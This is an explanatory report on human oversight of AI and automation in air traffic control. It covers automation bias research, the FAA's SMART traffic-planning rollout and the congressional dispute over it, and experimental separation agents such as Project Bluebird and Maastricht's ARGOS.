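# AI in air traffic control, piloting, weather forecasting and legal research, and where human oversight is still required

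## The four jobs and what it means to oversee a machine

Air traffic controllers, airline pilots, weather forecasters and lawyers have worked with computers for decades. Autopilots fly most of an airline flight, forecasters work from the output of numerical models, and lawyers search databases instead of printed books. Machine learning is newer. Engineers fit this kind of software to data instead of writing out its behaviour as rules, and it now helps to plan air traffic, predict the paths of hurricanes and draft legal arguments. It is mostly used for decision support, where the software recommends something and a person accepts or rejects the recommendation.

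Human oversight is a person's duty and practical ability to check, reject or override what a machine proposes or does. A person can have the duty without the ability, for example when they are fully responsible for a machine's output but lack the time, or have lost the skill, to find its mistakes.

### What each job decides

A controller's central task is separation, which means keeping aircraft at least a prescribed distance apart. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Air Traffic Controllers* puts the number of US controller jobs at 24,000 in 2025, in control towers, approach facilities and en-route centres. Controllers make separation decisions in seconds or a few minutes, by radio, for several aircraft at once. Most errors cause no harm because the prescribed distances include a margin, but the worst can kill everyone on two aircraft. Other specialists handle traffic flow management, adjusting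 schedules and routes ahead of time so that no part of the airspace gets more traffic than it can handle. They have hours to decide, and their errors mostly cause delays.

Airline pilots decide whether to take off, continue, divert or break off a landing, and what to do when equipment fails. The time they have to decide varies widely within one flight. An engine failure on the runway leaves a second or two to decide whether to stop or take off, while a storm at the destination may leave an hour for discussion. For long stretches, the crew supervises the systems that are flying the aircraft. An error at the wrong moment can kill everyone on board.

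Forecasters turn model output, observations and local knowledge into an official forecast, and decide when to warn the public. They have hours to prepare a routine forecast but only minutes to issue a tornado warning. Missing a warning can lead to deaths, while issuing an unnecessary one wastes money and makes the public less willing to heed the next. Forecasters have an advantage in reviewing machines because they can soon compare the model's forecast and their own with the actual weather.

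A lawyer doing research works out which statutes and past cases govern a dispute, what they mean, and whether they are still good law. This usually takes hours or days, and the opposing side and the judge can check the result. Most errors harm the client, who loses an argument or the case. A lawyer who cites a case that does not exist may also face a fine or professional discipline. If nobody notices the false citation, a court may base its decision on it.

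### Law, professional duty and agency policy

Pilots are legally obliged to oversee the machine. Under *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, a rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations, the captain is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the aircraft's operation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the captain may depart from the flight rules as far as the emergency requires. The rule applies however much of the flying the autopilot does. To change it, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would ordinarily have to publish a proposal, invite comments and answer them.

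Lawyers are bound mainly by professional duty. Rules of conduct require competence and honesty towards the court, and licensing bodies can punish breaches. Courts add their own rules and penalties, so the duty also has legal backing. Because these obligations are general, they covered AI tools from the start without amendment. Their generality also makes them vague. A duty of competence, for example, does not specify how many citations a lawyer must open and read.

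Agency policy governs much of the daily work of controllers and government forecasters. The FAA's *General Control*, a chapter of its order on controllers' procedures, gives first priority to separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts and leaves the ranking of other duties to the controller's "good judgment". It also gives automated procedures preference over non-automated ones when workload, communications and equipment permit. An agency can revise such instructions quickly. The FAA issued the current edition of the order, *Air Traffic Control* (2025), in February 2025, and in March 2026 it used a notice to introduce interim procedures for separating helicopters.

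The grounds for requiring human oversight overlap. For example, a federal regulation requires tower controllers to follow the FAA's manuals, so they are legally bound by rules that the agency writes and can change.

The FAA addressed a dispute over whether this difference matters in *Elimination of the Air Traffic Control Tower Operator Certificate* (2015). The agency had stopped requiring its tower controllers to hold a certificate set out in regulation if they already held a credential set out in FAA orders. The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, objected that the agency could change its orders at will, without following the procedure required for changing regulations. The FAA replied that the credential was stricter. It requires a new skills evaluation every two years, whereas the old certificate never expired, and it covers approach and en-route controllers,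 who had never needed the certificate. A separate safety office within the FAA must also accept changes to the training orders. These are good answers about the quality of the requirement in 2015, but they do less to address the union's worry that it could later change, since the safeguard the FAA described is one part of the agency checking another.

### Licensing a person and certifying a machine

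A licence is official permission for a person to do a job, given after training and tests. Certification is a regulator's finding that a machine or its software meets safety rules. American aviation law confusingly calls both documents certificates. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification* rules for aviation workers other than flight crew require an applicant for a tower controller's certificate to be at least 18 and pass a written test on subjects that include flight rules, traffic procedures and weather. Controllers must also pass a practical test to work a position in the tower. These requirements don't assess the software that controllers use.

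An airliner's minimum crew depends on both kinds of approval. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Composition of flight crew* forbids an airline to fly with fewer crew than the aircraft's approved documents require, and separately sets a minimum of two pilots. If a manufacturer convinced the FAA that a new airliner was safe with one pilot, the aircraft's documents would permit one, but airlines would still need two until the FAA amended the operating rule.

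Lawyers need a licence, but their research software needs no certification. US government forecasters need no licence, and the weather service itself decides which models are good enough to use. In both occupations, no outside regulator examines the machine beforehand, so the person who reviews its output has more responsibility for catching errors.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. Someone who acts on wrong advice makes an error of commission, as when a lawyer files a brief citing a case that the software invented. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a lawyer might see no warning beside a real case and rely on it, even though a higher court has overruled it.

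The condition about other evidence excludes some errors from the definition. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, note that a pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction when nothing available contradicts it has made a mistake without showing bias. They would also exclude errors by people whose workload made checking unreasonable. That matters for assigning blame, since an employer can create the second situation by giving one reviewer too much work. They separate a weak form of the bias, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which people see it and follow the machine anyway. The weak form looks like negligence, while the strong form is closer to surrendering one's judgment and might not be cured by making the evidence easier to see.

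*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports one of the founding experiments. Eighty students each completed eight trials of just over eight minutes on a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed buttons to respond to 100 events, in which their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered a red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and map were always right. The experimenters had programmed the aid to miss six events and give wrong advice on six others.

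Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the detailed figures. On the six events without a prompt, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, or 41%, while students without an aid missed 0.18, or 3%. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, or 65%, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed it every time.

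The aid flagged 94% of events, but the students who used it guessed about 81%. They underrated the aid but followed it anyway, so simple overconfidence in the machine does not explain their behaviour well. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Skitka told Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) that part of the reason was that "People like to take short cuts".

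According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, but this is true only of the events where the aid failed. Over all 100 events the aided group did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. Aided students gave about eleven more correct responses than unaided students on the 88 events the aid handled properly, and about six fewer on the other twelve. Even with failures that frequent, the aid was worth having, at least if every event matters equally. Events in a cockpit do not matter equally, yet a missed radio call and an engine shut down by mistake would each count as one error in a total like this.

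The participants were students earning course credit, with nothing at stake, which limits how well the percentages generalize. However, professional pilots have made the same kinds of error in simulators. A failure rate of twelve in a hundred is also far above what an airline would tolerate, but professionals using more reliable systems may not do better, because rarer failures may be harder to stay alert for.

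### Bainbridge's argument and deskilling

That last possibility is central to Bainbridge's short paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), written sixteen years before the experiment. Bainbridge argued that automation can expand the problems with human operators that it was meant to remove, drawing on industrial process control and some examples from aircraft.

The argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the operator gets little support in doing them. The main ones are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

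Taking over requires skills that fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute because people build this knowledge only by acting and seeing the results. An operator also needs a mental picture of what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to form one. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time, and must take over when something has already gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual.

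Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms help, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. A written log does not guarantee attention either, because operators can write down numbers without taking them in.

The computer has the job because it can decide faster and take more factors into account than a person. The person therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgment was inadequate for the task, it is unclear why it should prevail when the person and the computer disagree. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". The paper's final irony is that the most successful automatic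 systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the task. Bainbridge discussed both. She argued that former manual operators still relied on skills they had learned before automation, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. An organisation can therefore automate a task, see no decline for a decade, and discover the problem when its experienced staff retire.

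How much of this applies outside a control room depends on how much time the overseer has. The points about sudden takeover fit pilots and controllers closely. A lawyer can stop to look up a case, and confirming that it exists is much easier than finding it was. But lawyers face the impossible task again when they need to know whether the software missed a better case, because they would have to redo the research to find out.

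### Counting the errors that get through

The rate of uncaught errors equals the machine's error rate times the share of those errors that the reviewer misses. In a hypothetical example, if a machine errs in 5% of cases and the reviewer misses 20% of the errors, 1% of cases end up wrong. If a better machine errs in 1% of cases, but the reviewer has come to rely on it and misses 60% of the errors, 0.6% of cases end up wrong.

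The second arrangement lets through fewer errors per case because its machine is better, even though its reviewing is three times worse. In 1,000 cases, the first arrangement lets through ten errors and the second six. But people give good machines more work, and if the second arrangement handles 2,000 cases, it lets through twelve errors. Its total exceeds the original ten once volume grows by more than about two-thirds.

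With a 1% error rate, removing the review would leave 1% of cases wrong, the same share the worse machine left with a careful reviewer. On this arithmetic alone, a good enough machine makes the reviewer unnecessary, so the reasons for keeping one must come largely from factors the formula omits.

It leaves out severity and timing, though a controller who spots a bad instruction after the aircraft have passed each other has spotted it too late. It treats errors as separate events, but one flaw in a widely used weather model can mislead many forecast offices on the same morning. It holds the missed share fixed, but if Bainbridge is right, that share rises as failures become rarer and skills fade. It also leaves out the value of having a person who can do the job when the machine stops working.

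It also doesn't count the mistakes people make when the machine is right. Jovchevski and colleagues note the opposite of automation bias, in which people reject sound advice after seeing a system err. The 1999 experiment gives some idea of how many errors this leaves out. Students with the aid made about eleven errors per 100 events. About six came from the aid's failures, and the other five were wrong or missing responses to events on which its advice had been correct.

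## The FAA's SMART system for planning air traffic

The FAA began using AI to help plan US air traffic on 21 September 2026. Its system, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), predicts where traffic will exceed what an airport or a stretch of airspace can handle. It then recommends changes to schedules and routes, mostly before the flights leave. Controllers still keep the aircraft apart. A person has only seconds to check software that helps with separation, compared with hours for SMART's recommendations.

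### How traffic flow management works

Every runway and block of airspace has a limit on how many aircraft it can handle in an hour. Storms, closed runways and staff shortages lower that limit. Flow managers compare the limit with the expected traffic and delay or reroute some flights when traffic would exceed it.

Suppose airlines have scheduled 38 landings an hour at an airport, and a storm cuts its capacity to 28 for three hours. Each hour, ten more aircraft arrive than can land, so thirty are waiting when the storm ends. Even if the airport then returns to 38 landings an hour, the last of them waits about 45 minutes. Planners much prefer to hold aircraft at their departure airports, where they burn little fuel and no controller has to keep them apart. But if planners learn of the storm an hour ahead, flights from the opposite coast are already in the air and can't be held on the ground,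 so short flights take nearly all the delay.

Earlier warning lets planners spread the delay over more flights. But forecasts are less accurate further ahead, so planners who act six hours early will sometimes delay flights for a storm that never comes.

In *MODERN SKIES* (2026), its announcement of the SMART contract, the FAA conceded that it reacts to such problems more than it predicts them. Staff have to combine weather and airport capacity data from separate systems, often with "numerous screens and spreadsheets". The FAA wants to find conflicts days, weeks or even months in advance. Nobody can forecast a thunderstorm months ahead, so conflicts found that early would have to be in the airlines' schedules, such as more departures planned within 15 minutes than the runways can handle.

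### One recommendation, from data to decision

*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), an article on the aviation news site AVweb, reports that SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. If storms are forecast west of Washington at 4 p.m., for example, SMART might project that one sector, a block of airspace handled by a controller or a small team, will have more aircraft at that time than its staff can manage. It might recommend that a flight from Atlanta to Reagan National Airport take a route further east.

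FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the projection and forward the recommendation to the Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, which manages traffic flow nationwide. The command centre passes it to the facility responsible for that airspace. Managers at the facility then decide whether to act on it (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*). If they accept it, the flight gets its new route, and controllers separate it from other traffic as usual.

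People therefore have several chances to stop a bad recommendation, and usually enough time, but they are limited in what they can check. A local manager may know that two controllers have called in sick or that a runway will reopen early, but cannot recompute a projection drawn from 200 data streams. The manager can only judge whether the result looks reasonable, which is Bainbridge's problem again, though with more time to decide. Three layers of review may also catch fewer errors than three independent checks would, because a manager who knows that two offices have already approved a recommendation may examine it less carefully.

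The reviewers also see only what SMART produces, so if it fails to predict an overload, they have no recommendation to question. This can lead to errors of omission like those Skitka's students made. Flow managers are better protected than the students were, because the FAA runs SMART alongside its older planning systems and controllers can still ask for less traffic when a sector fills up. This protection lasts only as long as planners keep checking the older systems.

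Air traffic managers will find it harder to learn when to trust SMART than weather forecasters do with their forecasts, because forecasters can compare yesterday's forecast with yesterday's weather. If a manager accepts a recommended reroute and the sector stays quiet, the manager cannot tell whether the reroute prevented congestion or whether there would have been none anyway. Rejected recommendations give the clearest feedback because managers can see whether congestion develops without the reroute.

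### What is known of the AI inside

Very little about SMART's method is public. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, introduces the method with the words "Using AI" and then lists the inputs. It describes a cloud-based platform that updates its forecasts and recommendations as conditions change through the day. Neither the fact sheet nor the contract announcement gives the type of model, its training data, or how often its predictions have been right.

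A system of this sort must at least predict traffic and capacity and choose which flights to move. Machine learning suits the prediction, while conventional optimisation could choose the flights by searching for the best set of changes within written limits. The FAA's two documents do not specify how SMART divides this work. The division matters to anyone checking the system, because an engineer can inspect a written limit but must judge a fitted prediction mainly by testing it on many days and counting the misses.

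The best public view of the technology comes from Flyways AI, an earlier tool from Air Space Intelligence, the start-up that won the SMART contract. The company built it with Alaska Airlines, which operates roughly 1,500 flights a day and has used the tool since 2021. Michigan Public's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, an NPR report, describes its use by the airline's dispatchers, who plan routes and follow flights from the ground. Flyways gathers the traffic, wind and weather data that dispatchers otherwise read from as many as five screens, predicts the conditions a flight will meet, and suggests more efficient routes for the dispatcher to choose from.

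Alaska Airlines says Flyways cuts its flying time by tens of thousands of hours a year and its fuel use by about a million gallons. These numbers are hard to reconcile. The FAA's results for SMART work out to about 480 gallons of fuel for each hour saved, and at that rate a million gallons corresponds to about 2,100 hours. The airline may measure hours and fuel differently, but its figures are a weak basis for predicting what SMART will do.

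Bret Peyton, who runs Alaska's network operations control, told NPR that it took a while to convince dispatchers that Flyways was a decision aid and would not "run rogue", but that they accepted it quickly once they saw results. Good results are a reasonable basis for trust, but that trust can also lead people to stop checking. Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of the company that makes Flyways, has said that the tool's users had spent 10 or 20 years making decisions from static displays before they had a predictive one. Those users can still compare the prediction with their own reading of the weather and traffic. Dispatchers who start their careers on Flyways may never learn to do that, which is the slow form of deskilling that Bainbridge described.

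Success at an airline also doesn't show that the approach would work for a whole country. Alaska Airlines' dispatchers look for better routes for their own flights, but the FAA has to divide scarce capacity among competing airlines, so a route that saves one airline ten minutes may delay another by fifteen.

### From three vendors to 22 centres

In May 2026 three companies were working on the project: Air Space Intelligence, the aerospace firm Thales and the software firm Palantir. Ogozalek and Pawlyk (2026) reported in POLITICO's *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* that Air Space Intelligence and Thales said the project was meant to reduce delays and ease controllers' work, and would not take over the second-by-second decisions that keep flights safe. Palantir declined to comment.

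The FAA chose Air Space Intelligence to build SMART on 22 June. The 12-year contract is worth $875 million, an average of about $73 million a year. SMART accounts for only part of that total because the company must also build Flow Management Data and Services, the command center's new main software, which will supply the traffic data that SMART uses.

The plan that summer was for a first demonstration in September, in en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above, according to AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*. The FAA began using SMART that month, thirteen weeks after awarding the contract, in a limited mode for flights at Reagan National, Washington Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. It said then that it would expand the system gradually over the next several months, Belmore (2026) reported in *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool*. On 10 November,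 50 days after the launch, the agency announced that it was extending SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports.

### What the reported savings amount to

The FAA gave its first results with the November announcement. The 180 flights that SMART had helped to reroute saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each.

SMART changed the routes of 180 flights over 50 days, or 3.6 a day. This saved 30 hours of flying and at most 14,400 gallons of fuel in total, or 36 minutes and 288 gallons a day across three airports. Reagan National alone handles about 24 million passengers a year, which is more than 400 flights a day even at 150 passengers a flight. SMART therefore changed the routes of fewer than one in a hundred flights, and if all 36 minutes had been saved at Reagan, the average saving there would have been about five seconds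 a flight.

Starting small is arguably the responsible way to introduce SMART, but the first 50 days provide very little evidence about how a national system would perform. They provide even less about safety, because serious errors in air traffic are so rare that 180 reroutes could easily pass without one even if SMART made such errors more likely.

The ten-minute average saving also depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and the published figures do not show how the FAA made that estimate. FAA planners and airline dispatchers rerouted flights around storms long before SMART, so they might have moved some of the 180 flights anyway. The average covers only rerouted flights, so it leaves out any flight that lost time because a rerouted one took its place. The FAA counted the reroutes but did not give the number of recommendations that specialists or local managers turned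 down, which would be the most direct evidence of whether human review changes any decisions.

In a convincing test, reviewers would approve recommendations as usual, and a coin toss would decide which of the approved ones the FAA carried out. With 180 flights, about 90 would fly the new route and 90 the old one. If arrival times typically vary by about 30 minutes for other reasons, chance alone would make the two groups' averages differ by about four and a half minutes, so a real saving of ten minutes would probably show. Planners would need to be free to override the coin toss whenever a reroute mattered for safety.

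That test would measure the effect on the rerouted flights but miss any delay passed on to others. To include that delay, the FAA would have to compare total delay between days or regions with and without SMART. An effect of 36 minutes a day would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary effects of weather, so this comparison would only work at a larger scale. Switching the system on at the 22 centres in random order over several months would have been a good way to make it. The FAA could still get some of the same evidence by turning SMART off in randomly chosen regions on randomly chosen days.

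Members of Congress asked in October about a 90-day evaluation, so the FAA had one in mind. If the 90 days began at the launch, they end on 20 December, which means the FAA announced the national extension 40 days before the full results could be available.

### The dispute over the rollout

On the day SMART launched, Don Beyer, the Virginia Democrat whose House district includes Reagan National Airport, called on the FAA to suspend it. In January 2025, an airliner and a military helicopter had collided near the airport, killing 67 people. In his office's *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (2026), he said he had learned on launch day that the FAA had neither consulted controllers on the design nor trained them before putting SMART into use. He wanted it suspended until controllers' feedback and independently verified stress tests had shown it to be safe.

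Beyer described SMART as an "air traffic control system" that people's lives depend on, but the FAA has described a more limited system. The agency said that SMART cannot replace controllers or take control of an aircraft, that FAA staff review every recommendation, and that local leaders may decline any of them. In CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said "hell no" to replacing controllers with AI.

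SMART poses an indirect risk to safety. If it underestimates the traffic in a sector, controllers there must separate more aircraft than planned. They can slow or hold the traffic, so most such errors should end in delays, but the errors also reduce the safety margin for other mistakes.

Beyer's complaint about training is harder to dismiss. The arrangement depends on local managers being able to say no, and a manager who has never learned where SMART tends to go wrong has little basis for refusing. The FAA could fairly answer that specialists in Washington run the system and that most controllers never use it. But its contract announcement promised that controllers would be able to see weather and flight paths together on one display, so some of them will be users too.

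Beyer had his information second-hand. A letter of 9 October from more than two dozen lawmakers, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), is consistent with his account but also relies on unnamed sources. Those sources said frontline staff heard of the rollout "mere days in advance or not at all". The lawmakers wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports, and asked the FAA to suspend the system until the agency had answered their questions.

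The controllers' union had been inclined to support SMART. Before the launch, its president, Nick Daniels, described the tool as preplanning and said that humans would still separate aircraft. But he had also argued, in written testimony to Congress on the FAA's staffing and modernisation, that the union must remain a partner in such work. If Beyer's account is right, the FAA disregarded that advice when it built SMART.

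The chief executives of United, Delta, American and Southwest praised SMART in the FAA's launch announcement. United and Delta were already customers of Air Space Intelligence. Three days earlier, POLITICO had reported that airlines were privately "panicking" about the speed of the rollout. Airlines may want better planning but still fear a hurried change to their operations. They may also fear losing control of their timetables, which are commercial assets. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford apparently thought that worry needed an answer, as CAPA's *FAA Administrator* reports his denial that the platform is meant to "nationalise" airline schedules.

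Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reported that by 2 October Beyer was describing "a good conversation" with Bedford that had eased some of his worries. When the FAA announced the national extension a month after the other lawmakers' letter, it did not address their questions about testing and training. Two weeks later, House Democrats were still asking for details on both, and on oversight, according to Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*.

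### Controller staffing

Beyer also objected to using AI as a substitute for rebuilding the controller workforce. In May the FAA (2026) set a target of 12,563 fully certified controllers and reported about 11,000 in post, leaving roughly one position in eight unfilled. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure of 24,000 controller jobs covers a wider group. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Extends Northeast ATC Staffing Relief* that shortages were still affecting several major airports in June 2026, when the FAA extended relief measures in the Northeast.

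Another 4,000 controllers are in training, but about 1,000 of them had already certified at one facility and are now learning another. The FAA aims to hire 2,200 people in fiscal year 2026, 2,300 in 2027 and 2,400 in 2028. A new hire can take more than two years to certify fully, so many of this year's recruits will not work on their own at every position until 2028 or later.

These targets suggest that the FAA is not using SMART in place of hiring. But the agency links the two in its workforce plan, which includes AI tools that simulate traffic before the day of departure to make the airspace less complex to manage. SMART also uses controller staffing as an input, so it can recommend sending flights around a sector that is short of people. Rerouting should help the controllers on duty, but it could also make the shortage less visible by spreading its effects across hundreds of small schedule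 changes that few passengers notice, which would weaken the pressure to fill the posts.

### Whether law or policy requires the review

Of the human checks on SMART, the controller's responsibility for separating aircraft has the firmer legal basis. It is set out in FAA orders that a federal regulation requires tower controllers to follow. The review of recommendations in Washington, Warrenton and the local facility appears to be agency policy. The FAA has described this review in public statements, but neither the fact sheet nor the contract announcement cites a regulation or order that requires it.

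If so, the FAA could shorten the chain without a public proposal or comment period. It might have sensible reasons to do so. Specialists can study each reroute when there are 3.6 a day, but if a national system produced hundreds, the agency would be under pressure to approve routine recommendations automatically or treat a manager's silence as consent. Managers could still refuse a recommendation, but they would have less time to decide whether to.

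Congress could prevent that by writing the review into law or by attaching conditions to its funding for modernising air traffic control, which came to $12.5 billion in 2025. A letter from individual members does not bind the FAA, which went ahead with the national extension while the October letter's questions about testing and training were still unanswered.

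## AI and the task of keeping aircraft apart

SMART helps managers plan traffic hours ahead, but controllers still keep aircraft apart. Researchers in Britain and at a European control centre in Maastricht want to automate part of that job. In January 2026 neither group had a system in live use, and the better documented system had not met the safety standard of a first course for human trainees.

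### How long a controller has

Controllers normally keep cruising aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, so one aircraft may pass directly over another if it is 1,000 feet higher. Nearer to airports, the horizontal minimum is often 3 nautical miles. Controllers there may also use visual separation, in which a pilot who can see another aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it. US rules set no minimum distance for visual separation.

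Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are 20 nautical miles apart and flying head-on at 480 knots each. They close at 960 knots, or 16 miles a minute, and meet in 75 seconds. The controller has 56 seconds before they are within 5 miles of each other. If one climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, it needs 30 seconds to gain 1,000 feet. That leaves 26 seconds to notice the problem, decide what to do, give the instruction, hear the pilot repeat it and wait for the aircraft to respond.

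Controllers try to spot conflicts several minutes ahead, when a small turn is enough to fix them. But a prediction made eight minutes ahead depends on the wind and on how fast each aircraft climbs, so a controller who acts that early will move some aircraft that would have missed each other anyway.

### Detection, resolution and instruction

A conflict is a pair of aircraft that will come too close unless somebody changes their paths. The controller has to detect the conflict, then resolve it by choosing which aircraft to move and whether to change its heading, altitude or speed. The change must not create a new conflict with a third aircraft, and each flight still has to leave the sector at the place and altitude agreed with the next controller. The controller then gives the instruction by radio or data link and checks that the pilot follows it.

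Software already does much of the work of detecting when aircraft may come too close to each other. Current tools predict flight paths and identify possible conflicts, but no system in use automates the controller's decision, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026).

Some European tools fall somewhere between detecting conflicts and resolving them. They let a controller try out an instruction before giving it ("what-if") or see which alternatives are free of conflicts ("what-else"). If only two altitudes are safe, showing them to the controller comes close to recommending one. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced conflict detection and resolution support tools ease complex traffic management tasks* reports that such tools gave controllers better awareness of the traffic and larger separation margins. Its evidence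 came from simulations and a shadow-mode trial, in which software runs alongside real operations without affecting them.

### Project Bluebird

Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider. Its researchers are developing AI agents, programs that control simulated traffic by themselves. The agents practise in a digital twin, a computer model of real airspace. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes the twin that the project built for the London Area Control Centre.

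Most earlier research tested such programs on simplified problems that the researchers had invented. Carvell and colleagues used the five-month course that every new NATS trainee takes, and spent a year adapting it in workshops with working controllers and instructors. Each agent then controlled traffic in a fictional sector for three half-hour exercises that the project had held back for testing. An instructor watched and wrote a report on each run, and a certified assessor used the reports to give the final grades. A candidate has to be satisfactory in every area to pass.

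The researchers tested two agents. Hawk follows rules that the team wrote after interviewing experts. Falcon searches for a set of routes and altitudes that keeps the aircraft apart and gets them to their exits efficiently. Neither learned its behaviour from data, so these results provide little evidence of how well machine learning would do.

Carvell and colleagues report whether each agent met the assessor's standard in four areas:

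| Agent and test date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Not met | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Not met | Met | Met | Met |

Hawk improved a lot in seven months, after its developers rewrote its logic in response to the assessor's comments. Some of that improvement might not carry over to other traffic, especially if the second test reused the exercises from the first.

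The assessor's comments record no loss of separation by either agent, so the safety grade needs explaining. NATS teaches trainees to *ensure* separation, which is stricter than maintaining it. For example, one aircraft may have to climb through the altitude of another that is crossing its path. A controller could clear it all the way up, expecting it to pass well behind the other aircraft. That will probably work, but if the aircraft climbs late or the radio fails, nothing keeps the two apart. To ensure separation, the controller would stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two have passed. The assessor noted one unsafe instruction by Hawk and six failures to ensure separation.

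Judging technique is a sensible way to assess safety because the agents handled so little traffic. An agent that lost separation once an hour on average, a disastrous rate, would still get through 90 minutes without a loss more than a fifth of the time. The number of losses over three exercises is therefore weak evidence of how safe an agent is, while an experienced instructor can see a risky habit before it causes a loss.

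Instructors' marks are only useful if instructors agree. To check this, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently mark each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, which is moderate agreement (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship). The instructors marked agents about as consistently as trainees.

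The agents are a long way from live use. They have not passed a course that human trainees take early in their training, and the test left out radio communication and most negotiation with neighbouring sectors. The project's next big step is a live shadow trial of one sector, which *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) lists among its aims. Aerospace America reported plans for a 2026 experiment in which an agent would receive real-time data on aircraft. Such a trial can test whether an agent copes with real traffic, but only until the agent's decisions differ from the human controller's. The aircraft obey the controller, so from then on the traffic no longer reflects what the agent would have done.

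However, NATS has already put the project's technology to one real use. In autumn 2025, it assessed applicants for controller training on a platform based on the digital twin (NATS, 2026).

### Maastricht's plan to skip the monitoring stage

EUROCONTROL, a European air traffic organisation, runs a centre at Maastricht that controls traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, its planned ARGOS system will propose the best conflict-free solutions to controllers and, in some conditions such as night traffic, carry them out itself.

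In his slides *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, Peter Hendrickx, the centre's head of air traffic management development, compares two routes to full automation. One is to give software more and more tasks in all traffic, which inevitably leads to a stage where it makes most decisions and people monitor it. The other is to fully automate simple situations early, then gradually widen the range of situations. Maastricht chose the second route because it avoids the monitoring stage.

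Having software control the routine flights in an airspace while a controller handles the rest directly addresses Bainbridge's warnings about monitoring, but only partly. A routine flight may meet a storm or lose an engine, and a controller who has not been following it must then take over. The controller also has to keep their own flights away from the ones the software is handling. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst examine this kind of arrangement in *Flight-Based Control Allocation*. Much depends on how well the centre can tell in advance which flights are routine.

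According to the slides, ARGOS allows for uncertainty by requiring more separation the further ahead it predicts. Aircraft must be 5 miles apart now, 6 miles apart one minute ahead and 8 miles apart eight minutes ahead. The head-on aircraft in the earlier example would be 128 miles apart eight minutes before meeting, so the software would have plenty of time to make a small change. Machine learning helps to predict speeds and climb rates from details such as the aircraft type, the airline and the temperature. Carvell and colleagues report that the part that finds solutions uses hand-written methods, and that ARGOS was still a prototype and not yet in operation.

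If ARGOS starts to separate aircraft by itself, legal responsibility may also shift. Hendrickx expects liability to move from individual operators to organisations and manufacturers, and from negligence to defects. After an accident, a court would then ask whether the software was defective, whereas today it might ask whether the controller was careless.

### How controllers respond to advice

In Bluebird's tests, the agents worked alone. How well an advisory system works also depends on what controllers do with its advice, and the evidence on that is older.

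Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers a conflict-detection aid in a simulator. When the aid worked, the controllers did better with it than without it. When it missed a conflict, they were less likely to notice the conflict than controllers without the aid were. Skitka's students showed the same pattern, but the controllers were professionals doing a version of their own job.

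Other researchers have worried about the opposite problem, that controllers will reject good advice because they would have solved the conflict differently. One controller might prefer to turn the aircraft behind, for example, and another to change an altitude. Borst, Westin and Hilburn (2012), in *An Investigation into the Use of Novel Conflict Detection and Resolution Automation*, call the fit between a person's strategy and a machine's "strategic conformance".

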